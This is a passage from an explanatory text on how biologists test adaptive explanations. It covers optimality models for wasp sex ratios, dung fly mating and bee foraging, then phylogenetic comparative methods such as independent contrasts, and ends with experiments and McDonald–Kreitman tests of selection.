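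Relatedness matters because a female's extra sons take matings from other mothers' sons. If those mothers are her sisters, the sons who lose matings are her nephews, who carry many of the same genes. This may also explain the 2014 result, since a female can raise her own success while lowering that of her relatives. According to JST's *A story of amazing cooperation!* (2021), sisters and unrelated females produced the same share of sons when researchers put them together in the laboratory. The wasps therefore do not seem to recognise relatives directly. Keio University's *Mystery Solved of Wasps That Barely Produce Males* (2021) explains that they probably judge relatedness by how far they have travelled. Laboratory wasps cannot fly to a distant nest, so they behave as if they had stayed among family.

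This revision changes one of the model's assumptions after a failed prediction, but it is better than most such changes. Abe and colleagues identified the family ties from DNA rather than inferring them from the shortage of sons. The revised model also distinguishes two groups of wasps that the old one treated alike. It would be more convincing if it passed a test on wasps that nobody had yet observed. Researchers could let some laboratory females fly a long way, keep their sisters at home, and then give both groups the same unrelated companions. If travel is the cue, only the females that flew should lay more sons.

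The solution also depends on what happens to the daughters. *Density-dependent dispersal promotes female-biased sex allocation in viscous populations* explains that, in a simple model where sisters tend to stay together, the rate of dispersal does not affect the best share of sons. Competition among brothers favours daughters, but daughters who stay also compete with their relatives for places to breed, and the two effects cancel exactly. Family ties therefore favour extra daughters only if the daughters escape some of this competition. *Cooperative interactions among females can lead to even more extraordinary sex ratios* raises the possibility that competition for mates does not fully explain ratios as extreme as those of *Melittobia*, and examines how mothers might also help each other.

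### How long should a dung fly mate?

Parker's study of the yellow dung fly uses a simpler model, in which a male has to divide his time. Females mate with several males, and Parker found by experiment that the second male to mate with a female fertilises about 80% of her eggs. A male who has mated therefore guards the female before searching for another. On average, searching and guarding took 156 minutes per female.

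Longer mating fertilises more eggs, but each extra minute adds less than the one before. If a male mates for c minutes and fertilises g(c) eggs, a full cycle takes 156 + c minutes, and his rate is

R = g(c) / (156 + c)

The male should stop mating when another minute with this female would gain him no more than his average rate per minute, that is, when g′(c) = g(c)/(156 + c). Parker calculated from the measured curve that the best mating time was 41 minutes. The flies mated for 36 minutes on average.

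A made-up curve with the same best time suggests that a difference of five minutes is small. Suppose a male fertilises a share 1 − e^(−0.0635c) of the available eggs in c minutes of copulation. His overall fertilisation rate is highest if he stops at 41 minutes, but stopping at 36 lowers it by only about 0.5%. Selection might be slow to remove so small a loss, and a minor disadvantage of longer copulation that Parker left out could easily make the shorter time better.

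Rice argues that a close prediction does not by itself show that an explanation is true. A fly might stop after 36 minutes because it has transferred all the sperm it can, in which case selection for a high fertilisation rate would have little to do with the timing. Parker's result is better than a lucky guess, because he measured the 156 minutes and the gains from longer mating and did not adjust them to make the prediction fit, but a wrong model can still match a single number by chance.

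The model makes further predictions that could distinguish between these explanations. With the same invented curve, halving the search and guarding time to 78 minutes lowers the best mating time to about 33 minutes, and doubling it to 312 minutes raises the best mating time to about 50. Males should therefore mate for longer where females are harder to find. If mating time depended only on how fast males transfer sperm, it should stay the same.

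### Choosing a currency after seeing the data

The currency is the easiest assumption to change. If animals do not maximise energy, perhaps they maximise safety, or some mixture of the two. Pierce and Ollason (1987) criticised models of how animals find food. They objected on several grounds, including the models' theoretical basis and the way biologists tested them. They accepted evolution but thought their criticism had consequences for adaptive explanations in general.

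Kim (2022) notes in *Evolution as Explanation* that neuroscientists who have not found a quantity that the nervous system seems to optimise can still claim that one exists and nobody has thought of it yet. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow initially proposed that nerve cells save effort by compressing information from the senses. Decades later, he decided that he had overemphasised compression and that repetition also has an important function. Repetition can, for instance, protect a signal from noise. But if both compressing and repeating information count as efficient, then efficiency alone doesn't predict which one nerve cells will do.

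The objection is obviously right in extreme cases. One could say that a dung fly that mates for 36 minutes is maximising how close it comes to 36 minutes, but that currency would explain nothing, even though it fits perfectly. Currencies that researchers actually propose are rarely so empty, and research on honeybees shows how to tell a useful one from one chosen only to rescue the model.

Honeybees often fly home with their crop, the stomach in which they carry nectar, only partly full. This is odd if they maximise the energy they bring back per minute, because they could collect more before the long flight home. In 1985 Paul Schmid-Hempel, Alejandro Kacelnik and Alasdair Houston compared that currency with another, energy gained per unit of energy used. Flying with a heavier load uses more energy, so a bee maximising the second currency should turn back earlier. The second currency fitted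 the bees' behaviour better.

The following invented figures show how two reasonable currencies can disagree.

| | Part load | Full load |
|---|---|---|
| Energy collected | 20 | 40 |
| Energy spent | 2 | 5 |
| Length of trip in minutes | 10 | 16 |
| Net gain per minute | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Net gain per unit of energy spent | 9 | 7 |

A bee should collect a full load if energy gained per minute matters, and leave early with a partial load if energy gained per unit of energy spent matters. A researcher who sees bees leaving early can pick the second measure, or "currency", afterwards and declare the bees optimal. She could even invent a range of currencies by dividing the net energy gain by the minutes plus k times the energy spent, and varying k. With these figures, the partial load is best if k is above 3.1, and the full load is best if k is below it. A single observation can never show this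 model is wrong, because some value of k will always fit.

She can make it testable by keeping k fixed and changing the conditions. If she moves the flowers further apart, the same k has to predict how many flowers the bees visit before they return to the hive. If she needs a new k at each distance, the model has failed, even though it fits every observation. Schmid-Hempel and his colleagues varied the distance between flowers. The bees visited fewer flowers when the flights between them were longer, and one fixed currency accounted for the pattern.

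It also helps to have a reason to expect a particular currency before looking at the behaviour. Suppose a worker bee wears out after spending 1,000 units of energy on flying. Using the figures in the table, she could make 500 trips with part loads and bring home a net 9,000 units, or 200 trips with full loads and bring home 7,000. Part loads would then be better for her colony. But if she lives for a fixed time, say 8,000 minutes of flying, full loads would bring home 17,500 units and part loads only 14,400. The choice of currency therefore depends on what ends a worker's life, which researchers can study without looking at her loads. They could attach small weights to some bees and see whether those bees die after fewer days of foraging. If flying harder did not shorten the bees' lives, using gain per unit of energy spent as the currency would lose this justification, however well it fitted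 the loads they carried.

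## What can comparing species show about why a trait evolved?

Optimality models usually predict what members of one species should do, but biologists can also test an adaptive explanation by comparing many species. If a way of life favours a trait, species that live that way should have the trait more often than other species.

Comparing two species is not enough to show why a trait evolved, because any two species differ in many ways. Huey, Garland and Turelli (2019), in *Revisiting a Key Innovation in Evolutionary Biology*, illustrate this with a partly invented study of diving. A physiologist compares the heart and circulation of a muskrat, which lives in water, with those of a guinea pig, and attributes the differences to diving. But guinea pigs are also domesticated and come from high altitudes, while muskrats are wild and live at low altitudes. Their lineages separated tens of millions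 of years ago, so some differences may have evolved before muskrats took to water, and others may have accumulated by genetic drift.

Studying only one species can mislead biologists about why a trait evolved. Early researchers thought several features of the Galápagos marine iguana were adaptations to diving, but no one had yet measured the same features in related lizards that do not dive. In 1977, with those measurements available, biologists realised that many of these features are common to the whole family. The iguana's ancestors probably had them before entering the sea.

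### Testes and mating systems

A male gorilla is much larger than a male chimpanzee but has far smaller testes. In *Testis weight, body weight and breeding system in primates* (1981), Harcourt and colleagues tested whether competition between males' sperm could explain such differences. A fertile female chimpanzee mates with several males, whose sperm compete to fertilise her egg. A male who deposits more sperm has a better chance of becoming the father, so selection should favour large testes. A fertile female gorilla or orangutan normally mates with only one male, so extra sperm would gain him little.

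This explanation was based on the apes, so the apes could not also be used to test it. Harcourt and colleagues therefore predicted that, across primates, species in which several males mate with each fertile female would have larger testes for their body weight than species in which only one male does. They plotted testis weight against body weight for 33 species and drew a line through the points to show the typical testis weight at each body size. The species with several mates per female generally lay above the line and the others below it, as predicted.

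This was a real test because the other primates could have shown no pattern, or the opposite one. But other explanations were still possible. Some animals with short breeding seasons have unusually large testes, and a short season might also make it harder for one male to keep others away from the females. A short season could then cause both the large testes and the multiple mating. Harcourt and colleagues (1995), in *Sperm Competition*, checked this in 58 primate species, this time allowing for how the species are related. Testes were still much larger in species with several mates per female, and the length of the breeding season made no difference. The researchers noted, however, that few primates have very short breeding seasons.

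Males might instead need large testes because they mate often, whether or not they have competitors. Chimpanzees differ from gorillas in both respects, so comparing them cannot separate the two explanations. *Size is not everything* (Marel 2023), a study of 224 land mammals, offers some evidence. Testes were again larger in species where females mate with several males. Among those species, the ones with more litters per year had larger testes, but among monogamous species the ones with more litters had smaller testes. If the demand for sperm were all that mattered, species with more litters should have had larger testes in both groups. The number of litters is only a rough guide to how often males mate, so a better test would use species in which one male mates very often with females who have no other partner.

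The labels that biologists give to mating systems can also be wrong, since a female may mate with males that nobody saw. Soulsbury (2010), in *Genetic Patterns of Paternity and Testes Size in Mammals*, used three genetic measures of paternity. Testis size was related to how often a litter has several fathers and to the dominant male's share of the offspring, but not to how many young have fathers from outside the social group. The first two results fit the explanation. The third is a problem for it, although a father from outside the group need not have competed with a male inside it for the same egg.

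Biologists have also found the link between sperm competition and testis size in butterflies, bats and frogs, and among members of the same species, according to *Rapid decreases in relative testes mass among monogamous birds*. *Evolutionary trade-offs between testes size and parenting in Neotropical glassfrogs* compared 37 species and found that males had relatively larger testes in species where they did not care for their young. That may reflect a trade-off between caring and competing, or caring males may face less competition. Marel found no effect of paternal care on testis size in mammals.

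Comparing species does not always reveal a relationship. In *Sexual Selection and the Evolution of Brain Size in Primates*, Schillaci (2006) used relative testis size as a measure of sperm competition and found no significant link between it and brain size.

Harcourt and colleagues suggested that one could also infer a species' mating system from the size of its testes. Writers often do this for humans, whose testes are intermediate in size, and conclude that our ancestors were not strictly monogamous. Schrein, in *When Sperm Compete, Nature's Call Leads to Bigger … Testicles*, explains why this is risky. Human sperm are more like gorilla sperm than chimpanzee sperm in concentration and speed, which suggests little competition. Sperm competition may also have changed during human evolution, or larger testes may have some other benefit. A relationship that holds on average across primates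 can be a poor guide to a single species.

### Why relatives are not separate evidence

Suppose an ancestral monkey species evolved a longer tail and darker fur for unrelated reasons, then split into 20 species that kept both traits. A biologist who compares them with 20 species descended from a short-tailed, pale monkey will find a strong correlation between tail length and colour. Although she compared 40 species, the correlation may come from a single coincidence long ago.

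Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, made biologists take seriously the problem that related species are not independent data points. He simulated two traits that evolved independently of each other in two groups of 20 related species. The traits were unrelated within each group, but the groups had different averages, and a straight line can always be drawn through two points. An ordinary statistical test, counting the species as 40 separate cases, showed a significant relationship between the traits. Felsenstein calculated that the data contained closer to three independent points than 40.

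Choosing species at random does not make them independent data points. Felsenstein imagined two species that each give rise to 100 almost identical ones. A biologist who picks 50 of the 200 at random is still, in effect, looking at two species.

Relatedness does not cause this problem if a trait responds to the present environment almost at once, because species then keep little from their ancestors. Felsenstein doubted this is common and thought that biologists who assume it should say so.

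The core of Joseph Felsenstein's solution was in his 1968 doctoral dissertation, which he wrote after his first project failed. According to Huey and colleagues, his supervisor Richard Lewontin, later Gould's co-author, suggested that he write up "that tree stuff" instead.

### Comparing splits instead of species

Felsenstein's method, independent contrasts, compares the two sides of each split in the tree. After one species divides into two, each side evolves separately, so the difference between two sister species reflects only changes since they separated. The difference between another pair of sisters reflects other changes, which makes each pair a separate piece of evidence.

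The method needs a model of how traits change. Felsenstein assumed Brownian motion, in which a trait increases or decreases in many small random steps. The variance of the total change is proportional to the length of the branch.

In the four-species tree ((A,B),(C,D)), A and B are sisters, C and D are sisters, and every branch has length 1.

| Species | Trait x | Trait y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 |
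| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 12 |
| D | 12 | 10 |

If the biologist treats the four species as separate cases, the correlation between x and y is 0.88. To calculate the contrasts, the biologist first subtracts B's value for each trait from A's, and D's from C's. Each difference builds up along two branches of length 1, so its expected variance is twice the trait's rate of change.

She then replaces each pair with an estimate of its ancestor. Because the branches are equally long, this is the pair's average, which is 3 for both traits in the ancestor of A and B, and 11 for both in the ancestor of C and D. These are only estimates, so she adds their uncertainty to the branches below them. For two branches of lengths v₁ and v₂, the addition is

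v₁v₂ / (v₁ + v₂)

The added length here is 0.5, so each deep branch grows from 1 to 1.5. The difference between the ancestors therefore has an expected variance of 3. Finally, she divides each difference by the square root of its variance so that long and short branches count equally.

| Split | Difference in x | Difference in y | Variance | Scaled x | Scaled y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | −2 | 2 | 2 | −1.41 | 1.41 |
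| C minus D | −2 | 2 | 2 | −1.41 | 1.41 |
| Ancestor of A and B minus ancestor of C and D | −8 | −8 | 3 | −4.62 | −4.62 |

She could equally have subtracted A from B, which would reverse both signs in the first row. The correlation must not depend on that choice, so she measures the contrasts from zero and not from their average. Multiplying the scaled values in each row and adding them up gives −2 − 2 + 21.33 = 17.33. The squares of the scaled x values add up to 25.33, as do those of the y values, so the correlation is

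17.33 / 25.33 = 0.68

With so few species, neither correlation is statistically significant. If the traits were unrelated, a correlation at least as strong as 0.88, in either direction, would occur about 12% of the time according to the ordinary test. For the correlation of 0.68 between the contrasts, the figure is 32%.

The individual rows are more informative than the total because they show that the whole positive relationship comes from the one deep split. In both recent splits, the species with more of x has less of y. If x and y were body size and testis size, a biologist who saw only the correlation might conclude that larger bodies favour larger testes, even though the two most recent changes in the group went the other way.

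The method requires a tree with branch lengths, which few biologists had in 1985. Some of the paper's reviewers found its message "rather nihilistic" and wanted a simple method that did not need a tree. Felsenstein replied that he had none. At one of his seminars, a student whose name he never learned suggested the best substitute, which was to compare only pairs of close relatives, such as two seals, two whales and two bats, and count how often the traits differ in the same direction. If they did so in all of six pairs, the probability of a result that consistent by chance, in either direction, would be 1 in 32. This discards at least half the data, but it does not require knowing how seals are related to bats. DNA sequencing has since produced trees for many groups, and by 2018 Felsenstein's paper was the second most cited in its journal.

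### How one event can pass for many

Independent contrasts prevent a biologist from counting one event 20 times, but a single event can still decide the result if it is large enough. Suppose that C and D in the example each score 32 higher on both traits. Their ancestor then differs from that of A and B by 40 instead of 8. The two recent splits are unchanged, and in each the species that scores higher on one trait still scores lower on the other. Although only the size of the old event has changed, the correlation of the contrasts rises from 0.68 to 0.985. By the usual test, unrelated traits would produce a correlation this strong only 1.5% of the time.

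Independent contrasts can show a relationship between unrelated traits because the method assumes that traits change by small random steps on every branch. A large jump on one branch is very unlikely under that assumption, so when both traits jump on the same branch, the method counts it as strong evidence that they are connected. Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018), in *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods*, showed this by simulating two unrelated traits in two groups of species, with one sudden jump in both traits at the base of one group. The larger the jumps, the more often independent contrasts produced a significant relationship. Researchers can look for a contrast that lies far from the others and check whether the relationship holds without it. Many do, but Uyeda and colleagues note that the practice is not universal.

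The problem is easier to see in traits that a species either has or lacks. All mammals produce milk and have certain bones in the middle ear, and no other animals have either. In 2015 Wayne Maddison and Richard FitzJohn pointed out that a standard test would find these traits strongly correlated, although each arose once, on the same branch of the evolutionary tree. Darwin had already warned against such inferences.

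Uyeda and colleagues worked out why the test behaves this way. Suppose each of two traits arises exactly once and is never lost. If a branch makes up a share t/T of the tree's total length, the probability that both traits arise on it is (t/T)² if they are unrelated and t/T if they always change together. For a branch that makes up 1% of the tree, these probabilities are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, so this result is 100 times more likely if the traits are connected. If the biologist then adds enough fish and insects to double the length of the tree, it becomes 200 times more likely, although she has learned nothing more about mammals.

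The calculation makes sense for two traits picked at random, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if both had arisen on the same short branch. But biologists pay special attention to the features that distinguish a well-known group, and these arose on the same branch by definition. If ten features define mammals, they make 45 pairs, and every pair would pass the test.

Boyko and Beaulieu (2022), in *Reducing the Biases in False Correlations Between Discrete Characters*, measured how badly the test can perform. They built 100 data sets in which two traits occur together throughout one group and nowhere else. On average, a standard method of comparing models gave 92.5% of the weight to the model in which the traits influence each other. In another 100 data sets, where one trait arose once at the base of the group and the other changed repeatedly within it, that model received 99.96%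 of the weight. The method never favored the model in which the traits are independent.

Boyko and Beaulieu argue that false connections between traits are due in large part to the choice of models. The usual independent model assumes that a trait changes at the same rate everywhere on the tree. If a trait changes often in one group and never outside it, this model fits badly, and the connected model fits better because it allows rates to differ. They added a model in which rates can vary for unknown reasons unrelated to the other trait, and this greatly reduced the support for false connections. The remedy resembles what Gould and Lewontin asked for, since the adaptive explanation now has to fit the data better than a plausible alternative, not just a weak one. But if two traits arose together only once, no statistical model can show whether they would do so again.

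### Traits pulled towards an optimum

Brownian motion is an odd model of adaptation, because a trait that wanders at random has no tendency to stay where it works best. In 1997 Thomas Hansen introduced to comparative biology a model in which selection pulls a trait towards an optimum while chance pushes it about. Statisticians call it the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. If the trait starts at x₀, the optimum is θ and the strength of the pull is α, the expected value after a time t is

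θ + (x₀ − θ)e^(−αt)

Suppose the ancestors of a group weigh 10 kilograms and move to an island where the best weight is 20. If the pull toward that weight closes half of the remaining gap every million years, their descendants should average 15 kilograms after one million years and 17.5 after two. The spread between separate lineages levels off under this model because the pull brings back any that stray too far, whereas under Brownian motion the spread keeps growing.

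To test an adaptive explanation, biologists build a model in which species with different ways of life evolve toward different optimal values of the trait. They then check whether it fits better than a model with one optimum for all the species, or a model in which the optima depend on some other feature of the animals' lives.

Measurement error can make a better fit a false positive. Suppose the average squared difference between two species grows by 2 for every million years since they split. It should be 1 after half a million years and 20 after ten million. If errors in measurement add 1 to both, the figures become 2 and 21. The figure for the recent pair has doubled, while the figure for the old pair has risen by only 5%. A pull towards an optimum would also produce differences that start large and then grow comparatively little, so a researcher who ignores the errors may find a pull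 that does not exist.

Even if divergence between lineages really does level off, selection may not be the cause. For example, the share of one type of fibre in a muscle cannot exceed 100%, so lineages near that limit cannot keep diverging. A limit on which variants can develop would have the same effect.

A single ancient event can also make these models' results misleading. In 2009 Scales and colleagues measured the proportion of muscle fibres suited to short bursts of effort in 22 lizard species. They compared three explanations, in which the best proportion depends on how a lizard finds food, on how it escapes predators, or on both. The explanation based on escape fit the data best by a wide margin. This makes sense, because being caught by a predator is much worse for a lizard than missing a meal.

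Uyeda and colleagues noticed that the best-supported explanation was also the simplest one that allowed a change at the base of the horned lizards. Horned lizards are unusual in many ways, and some squirt blood from their eye sockets, so anything else that sets them apart might explain their muscles equally well. The researchers therefore analysed the data again with a model that could also place changes in the optimum wherever the data supported them. The escape explanation kept some of its support, partly because it covered other lizards as well, but a single change in the horned lizards received the most weight when it was included as a separate explanation. They concluded that the original finding holds up but has less evidence behind it than it had seemed to have.

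Programs that search a tree for changes in a trait's optimum can also encourage storytelling. Uyeda and colleagues warn that a researcher may let the program find the changes and then think of an adaptive reason for each. The search shows only where something changed, so any explanation invented afterwards needs its own test. The result would be stronger evidence if the researcher had named the right branch beforehand, out of the 42 on the lizard tree, though less so if she had picked the horned lizards because every specialist already knows they are strange.

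### Where a trait arose, and why

Some biologists doubt that comparing species can reveal much about selection, even when the statistics are sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Reeve and Sherman, and Armand Leroi and colleagues in a 1994 paper, among critics who see value in comparative methods but stress their limits. One basic objection is that an evolutionary tree can show where a trait arose and what else changed at that point, but not why the trait evolved.

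Genes that affect two traits at once, such as brain and body size in mice, could produce the same correlation in one lineage after another. The environment can also link traits that share no genes. In Felsenstein's example, cold weather might favour both large bodies and dark colours, so the two would evolve together repeatedly even though neither is an adaptation to the other.

In primates, the correlation between testis size and the rate of DNA change is probably a by-product of sperm production. Schrein describes a study by Alex Wong of DNA from 55 primate species, in which DNA had changed faster in species with larger testes. Making more sperm means copying more DNA, which creates more chances for mistakes. This can explain the correlation without assuming that selection favoured large testes because they sped up evolution, or faster change because it enlarged the testes.

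The best reply to the critics is to look for convergence, in which lineages independently evolve the same trait in similar circumstances. Suppose plants that live in deserts account for a quarter of an evolutionary tree's total branch length, and a certain kind of leaf has evolved only in those plants. If the leaf evolved once, the chance of that happening in a desert was 1 in 4 even if deserts had nothing to do with it. That chance is the same whether the plant has since given rise to one species or a hundred. If the leaf evolved six separate times, the chance that all six would happen in deserts by coincidence is 1 in 4,096.

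Repetition also makes it harder to attribute a trait to a peculiarity of a single lineage. The horned lizards differ from their relatives in many ways, any of which might have affected their muscles. If six unrelated groups of lizards had changed their muscles after changing how they escape from predators, an alternative explanation would need another feature that all six had acquired. But repetition does not rule out causes that recur along with the supposed one. Desert plants face intense sunlight as well as drought, and six origins in deserts would not show which one favoured the leaf. To separate the two, biologists would need plants from places that are dry but shady or sunny but wet.

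Olson and Arroyo-Santos mention that leaves worldwide tend to have more teeth along their edges in colder climates. This pattern suggests that temperature matters, but it does not show what the teeth do for the plant or whether plants with more of them leave more offspring.

The sperm competition explanation of testis size withstands these objections better than most. Shared genes might link mating habits to testis size in primates, but the same link would be surprising in butterflies, bats and frogs, whose bodies and ways of mating are so different. The explanation also specifies how larger testes help, since they produce more sperm. Cause and effect could still run the other way, with males that have large testes seeking more partners because they have sperm to spare. The order of events on the evolutionary tree can help test this. Sperm competition could have caused the growth if females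 usually began to mate with several males before testes grew larger, but not if large testes usually came first. Biologists have to infer that order from living species, because testes and mating habits rarely leave fossils.

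## What can experiments and DNA sequences show?

Species differ in many ways, so comparing them rarely isolates a single cause. An experimenter can change one trait of an animal, leave the rest alone, and see whether the animal does better or worse. Biologists cannot run such experiments on the past, but they can look for traces of past selection in DNA.

### Lengthening a widowbird's tail

Male long-tailed widowbirds in the Kenyan highlands are black with red wing patches and half-metre tails, while the females are dull-coloured. Darwin thought that such ornaments evolve because females prefer males that have them. Finding that males with longer tails have more mates would not be enough to show that he was right. Malte Andersson had earlier studied skuas, seabirds whose central tail feathers grow longer as they age. If widowbird tails did the same, females might be choosing older males,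 or the better territories that older males had won, rather than long tails.

Andersson (1982), in *Female choice selects for extreme tail length in a widowbird*, avoided this problem by changing the tails himself. He caught males that already held territories, shortened the tails of some, and lengthened the tails of others with quick-drying glue. A male's tail length then no longer depended on his age or health. Andersson told Sridhar (2017), in the interview *Revisiting Andersson 1982*, that he first planned to compare these birds with males he had only fitted with coloured rings. He then worried that the cutting and gluing might affect the birds, so he added a second control group to check.

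Andersson measured mating success by counting nests. Each week he searched every territory by walking back and forth in lines about two metres apart. According to Stanford University's *Sexual Selection*, the males did not differ significantly in mating success before the experiment. Afterwards, the males with lengthened tails gained the most new nests and those with shortened tails the fewest.

A rival explanation was that long tails help males compete with one another, and that females nest wherever the winners are. If so, males with shortened tails should have lost their territories sooner, but they kept them as long as the other males did. This is evidence against the rival explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a male might keep his territory but have to spend more time defending it and less time courting. Andersson also measured how much each male displayed before and after the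 operation, which is one way to check for such changes.

DNA tests of paternity did not yet exist, so Andersson could count the nests in a male's territory but not the chicks that male had fathered. Andersson also points out that his brief experiment could not show why females prefer long tails. A long tail might be a sign of good health. Or the preference might sustain itself, as Ronald Fisher had suggested, because females who choose long-tailed males have long-tailed sons, who attract many mates. Both explanations predict Andersson's result.

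More nests also do not necessarily mean higher fitness. Females preferred tails longer than normal, which raises the question of why males do not grow them. Perhaps long tails make males easier to catch or harder to feed. Researchers would have to follow the altered males for longer than one breeding season to find out.

### Pale and dark mice on two soils

The Sand Hills of Nebraska formed from pale quartz about 8,000 to 10,000 years ago. Deer mice there have paler backs than those on the darker soil nearby, and biologists have long supposed that the pale color hides them from birds. Barrett, Laurent and colleagues tested this idea in a large field experiment, which they described in *The fitness consequences of genetic variation in wild populations of mice* (2018) and then in *Science* as *Linking a mutation to survival in wild mice* (2019).

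The researchers built steel-walled enclosures of 2,500 square metres and used three on pale soil and three on dark soil. They removed the resident mice and kept out predators that hunt on the ground, but left the enclosures open to birds. They then caught 481 wild mice and put 75 to 100 in each enclosure, half from pale habitats and half from dark ones. After about three months, 60% of the mice on dark soil and 30% of those on pale soil were still alive. Mice in enclosures that matched their original habitat survived better than the others.

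Greater hardiness in one kind of mouse could not explain the results, because the hardier mice should then have survived better on both soils. But the local mice might have had some other advantage, such as being better at finding the local food. The researchers therefore measured five almost unrelated features of each mouse's colouring. Only the brightness of the back was consistently related to survival. Brighter mice survived better in all three pale enclosures and worse in all three dark ones, although the relationship was statistically significant in only four of the six.

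In one dark enclosure, being one standard deviation brighter than average lowered a mouse's relative survival by about 0.39. If 60% of average mice survived, only about 37% of mice that much brighter would.

Back colour affected survival and belly colour did not, as one would expect if birds were hunting the mice from above. The researchers saw owls hunting at the sites eight times in 70 nights, and earlier experiments had shown that owls can tell pale mice from dark ones even by moonlight. But the researchers did not record which mice the owls took, so they only inferred that birds caused the difference in survival. They could test this by covering some enclosures with netting. If birds are responsible, the advantage of matching the soil should disappear under the nets.

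This experiment also differs from Andersson's in that the researchers moved the mice but did not change their colour. Mice with pale backs may differ from dark ones in other ways that nobody measured. Dyeing some of the mice would separate the effect of colour from the effects of those other differences.

### Why the past is harder to test

Both experiments measured selection on living animals. Andersson concluded only that female preferences maintain the widowbird's long tail. This makes the tail an adaptation if adaptations include traits that selection only maintains. But female preferences may not have lengthened the tail in the first place. Males might have first evolved longer tails because they used them to threaten each other, and females might have developed a preference for them later. Cutting the tails of living birds cannot show which of these histories is correct.

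Experiments that last for many generations can at least show that a population evolves in the predicted direction. In Trinidad, John Endler and David Reznick moved guppies from streams with dangerous predatory fish to places without them. Over later generations, the males became brighter, and the guppies matured later and at a larger size. Reznick raised descendants of the transplanted fish in the laboratory alongside descendants of fish from the original stream, and the two groups still differed, so the change was inherited and not just a direct effect of living in a different place. The new sites might have differed in food or light as well as predators, so Endler also kept guppies in artificial ponds and added dangerous predators to only some of the ponds, where the males became duller.

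This shows that predators can cause such changes, but not that they caused the differences already present among wild guppies. An experiment makes a stronger case when combined with evidence about timing, as with the deer mice, which live on pale soil of known age. Discover's *Fast-Track Evolution Gave Rise to Deer Mouse's Pale Coat* reports that the genetic variant behind the pale coat appeared about 4,000 years ago, after the Sand Hills formed. If the variant had appeared and spread long before the pale sand existed, camouflage on sand could not explain its origin. Barrett and colleagues note that earlier studies had found signs of past selection on two of the variants they examined. No such dates or genetic evidence exist for the widowbird's tail.

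### Comparing differences between species with differences within them

In 1991 John McDonald and Martin Kreitman devised a test for past selection on a protein. It distinguishes between two kinds of change in a gene. A replacement change alters one of the protein's amino acids. A silent change alters the DNA but leaves the protein the same, because most amino acids have more than one DNA sequence that codes for them.

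Suppose that silent changes are neutral, and that replacement changes are either neutral or so harmful that selection quickly removes them. Suppose also that a gene produces one neutral replacement mutation for every ten silent ones. Each neutral mutation has the same chance of becoming fixed, so the fixed differences between two species should also include about one replacement for every ten silent changes. Variation within a species consists of neutral mutations still on their way to fixation or loss, so it should have the same ratio. McDonald and Kreitman (1991) state this prediction of equal ratios between and within species under neutral evolution in *Adaptive protein evolution at the Adh locus in Drosophila*.

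Helpful replacements disturb this balance because they spread quickly. In a population of N = 100,000 breeding individuals, a neutral mutation that becomes fixed takes about 400,000 generations on average. If selection changes a mutation's frequency x by sx(1 − x) per generation, a mutation with a 1% advantage (s = 0.01) takes roughly (2/s) ln(2N), or 2,400 generations. A biologist who samples the population today is therefore unlikely to catch it while it is still spreading. As a result, helpful mutations add to the differences between species but almost nothing to the variation within them.

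McDonald and Kreitman tried the test on *Adh*, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down alcohol, in three species of fruit fly. *Detecting positive selection in the genome* (Booker, Jackson and Keightley, 2017) gives their counts.

| | Fixed differences between species | Variation within species |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 7 | 2 |
| Silent | 17 | 42 |

Within the species there were 2 replacement changes and 42 silent ones. At the same ratio, the 17 silent differences between species would have come with about 0.8 replacement differences (17 × 2/42), but there were 7. If the true ratios were equal, an imbalance at least this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. McDonald and Kreitman suggested that selection had fixed the extra replacements because they were advantageous.

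Biologists call the estimated share of replacement differences that selection fixed α. It is one minus the expected number divided by the observed number:

α = 1 − (17 × 2)/(7 × 42) = 0.88

Selection fixed an estimated 88% of the replacement differences, or about six of the seven. The estimate is rough because it depends on only two replacement changes within species. With four, it would have been 77%.

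This is a better test than asking whether the protein looks well designed, because the counts could have been equal. But it does not identify which six replacements were helpful, or what they helped the flies to do. The new enzymes may have coped better with the alcohol in the rotting fruit that fruit flies eat, but the counts would be the same if selection had favoured enzymes that work better in the heat. To choose between these explanations, a biologist would have to make the old and new enzymes, compare them at different temperatures and with different amounts of alcohol, and then test whether any difference affects how many offspring the flies leave.

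### What can make the estimate wrong

The calculation assumes that replacement changes are never slightly harmful. Some are, and selection may take a long time to remove them, so they add to the variation within a species but rarely become fixed. Suppose there are 40 replacement and 100 silent differences between two species, and 20 replacement and 100 silent changes within one of them. The estimate is 50%. If the sample also includes 10 slightly harmful replacements, the estimate falls to 25%, even though the same number of helpful changes became fixed.

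Slightly harmful changes are usually rare in a population, so researchers can leave out rare variants. But Booker and colleagues note that the result then depends on an arbitrary cutoff for rarity. Newer methods use the frequencies of all the variants to estimate how harmful replacement mutations tend to be, and from that, how many would have become fixed if none were helpful.

A change in population size can bias the estimate in the other direction. In a small population, drift can fix slightly harmful replacements. If the population later grows, selection becomes better at removing new ones. A biologist who samples the species today finds many replacement differences from other species but little replacement variation within it, which looks like adaptation even though the extra differences were slightly harmful.

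The choice of species can greatly affect the result. Researchers twice estimated the share of differences between the house mouse and the brown rat that selection had fixed, using the variation within mice the first time and the variation within rats the second. The estimate was 32% with the mice and minus 29% with the rats. The share cannot be negative, so at least one assumption must be wrong. The researchers attributed the negative estimate to a collapse in the rat population, which had made slightly harmful variants more common. The collapse would hardly have affected the differences between mice and rats, which had accumulated over a much longer time.

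Selection on silent changes causes another error. Cells may translate some codons for an amino acid more efficiently than others, in which case selection can keep silent changes from becoming fixed. The replacements are then compared with too few silent differences, and the estimate of α comes out too high.

### Are most lasting changes adaptive after all?

If Kimura's neutral theory is right, α should usually be low. Early McDonald–Kreitman tests estimated α at up to about 40% in fruit flies but much lower in humans, where some estimates did not differ significantly from zero. Nicolas Galtier later studied 44 pairs of animal species and found an average α of more than 50%. Booker and colleagues say this result, taken at face value, strongly challenges the neutral theory, but they stress that the errors described above could inflate the figure. Estimates for several plants are close to zero.

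A species can have a high α without adapting quickly. Suppose a small population fixes 10 helpful replacements and 10 slightly harmful ones, so α is 50%. A larger population might fix the same 10 helpful ones but only 2 harmful ones, which would raise α to 83%. Similarly, Galtier found that α was higher in species with larger populations, but the rate of helpful replacements, measured against silent change, was not significantly related to population size.

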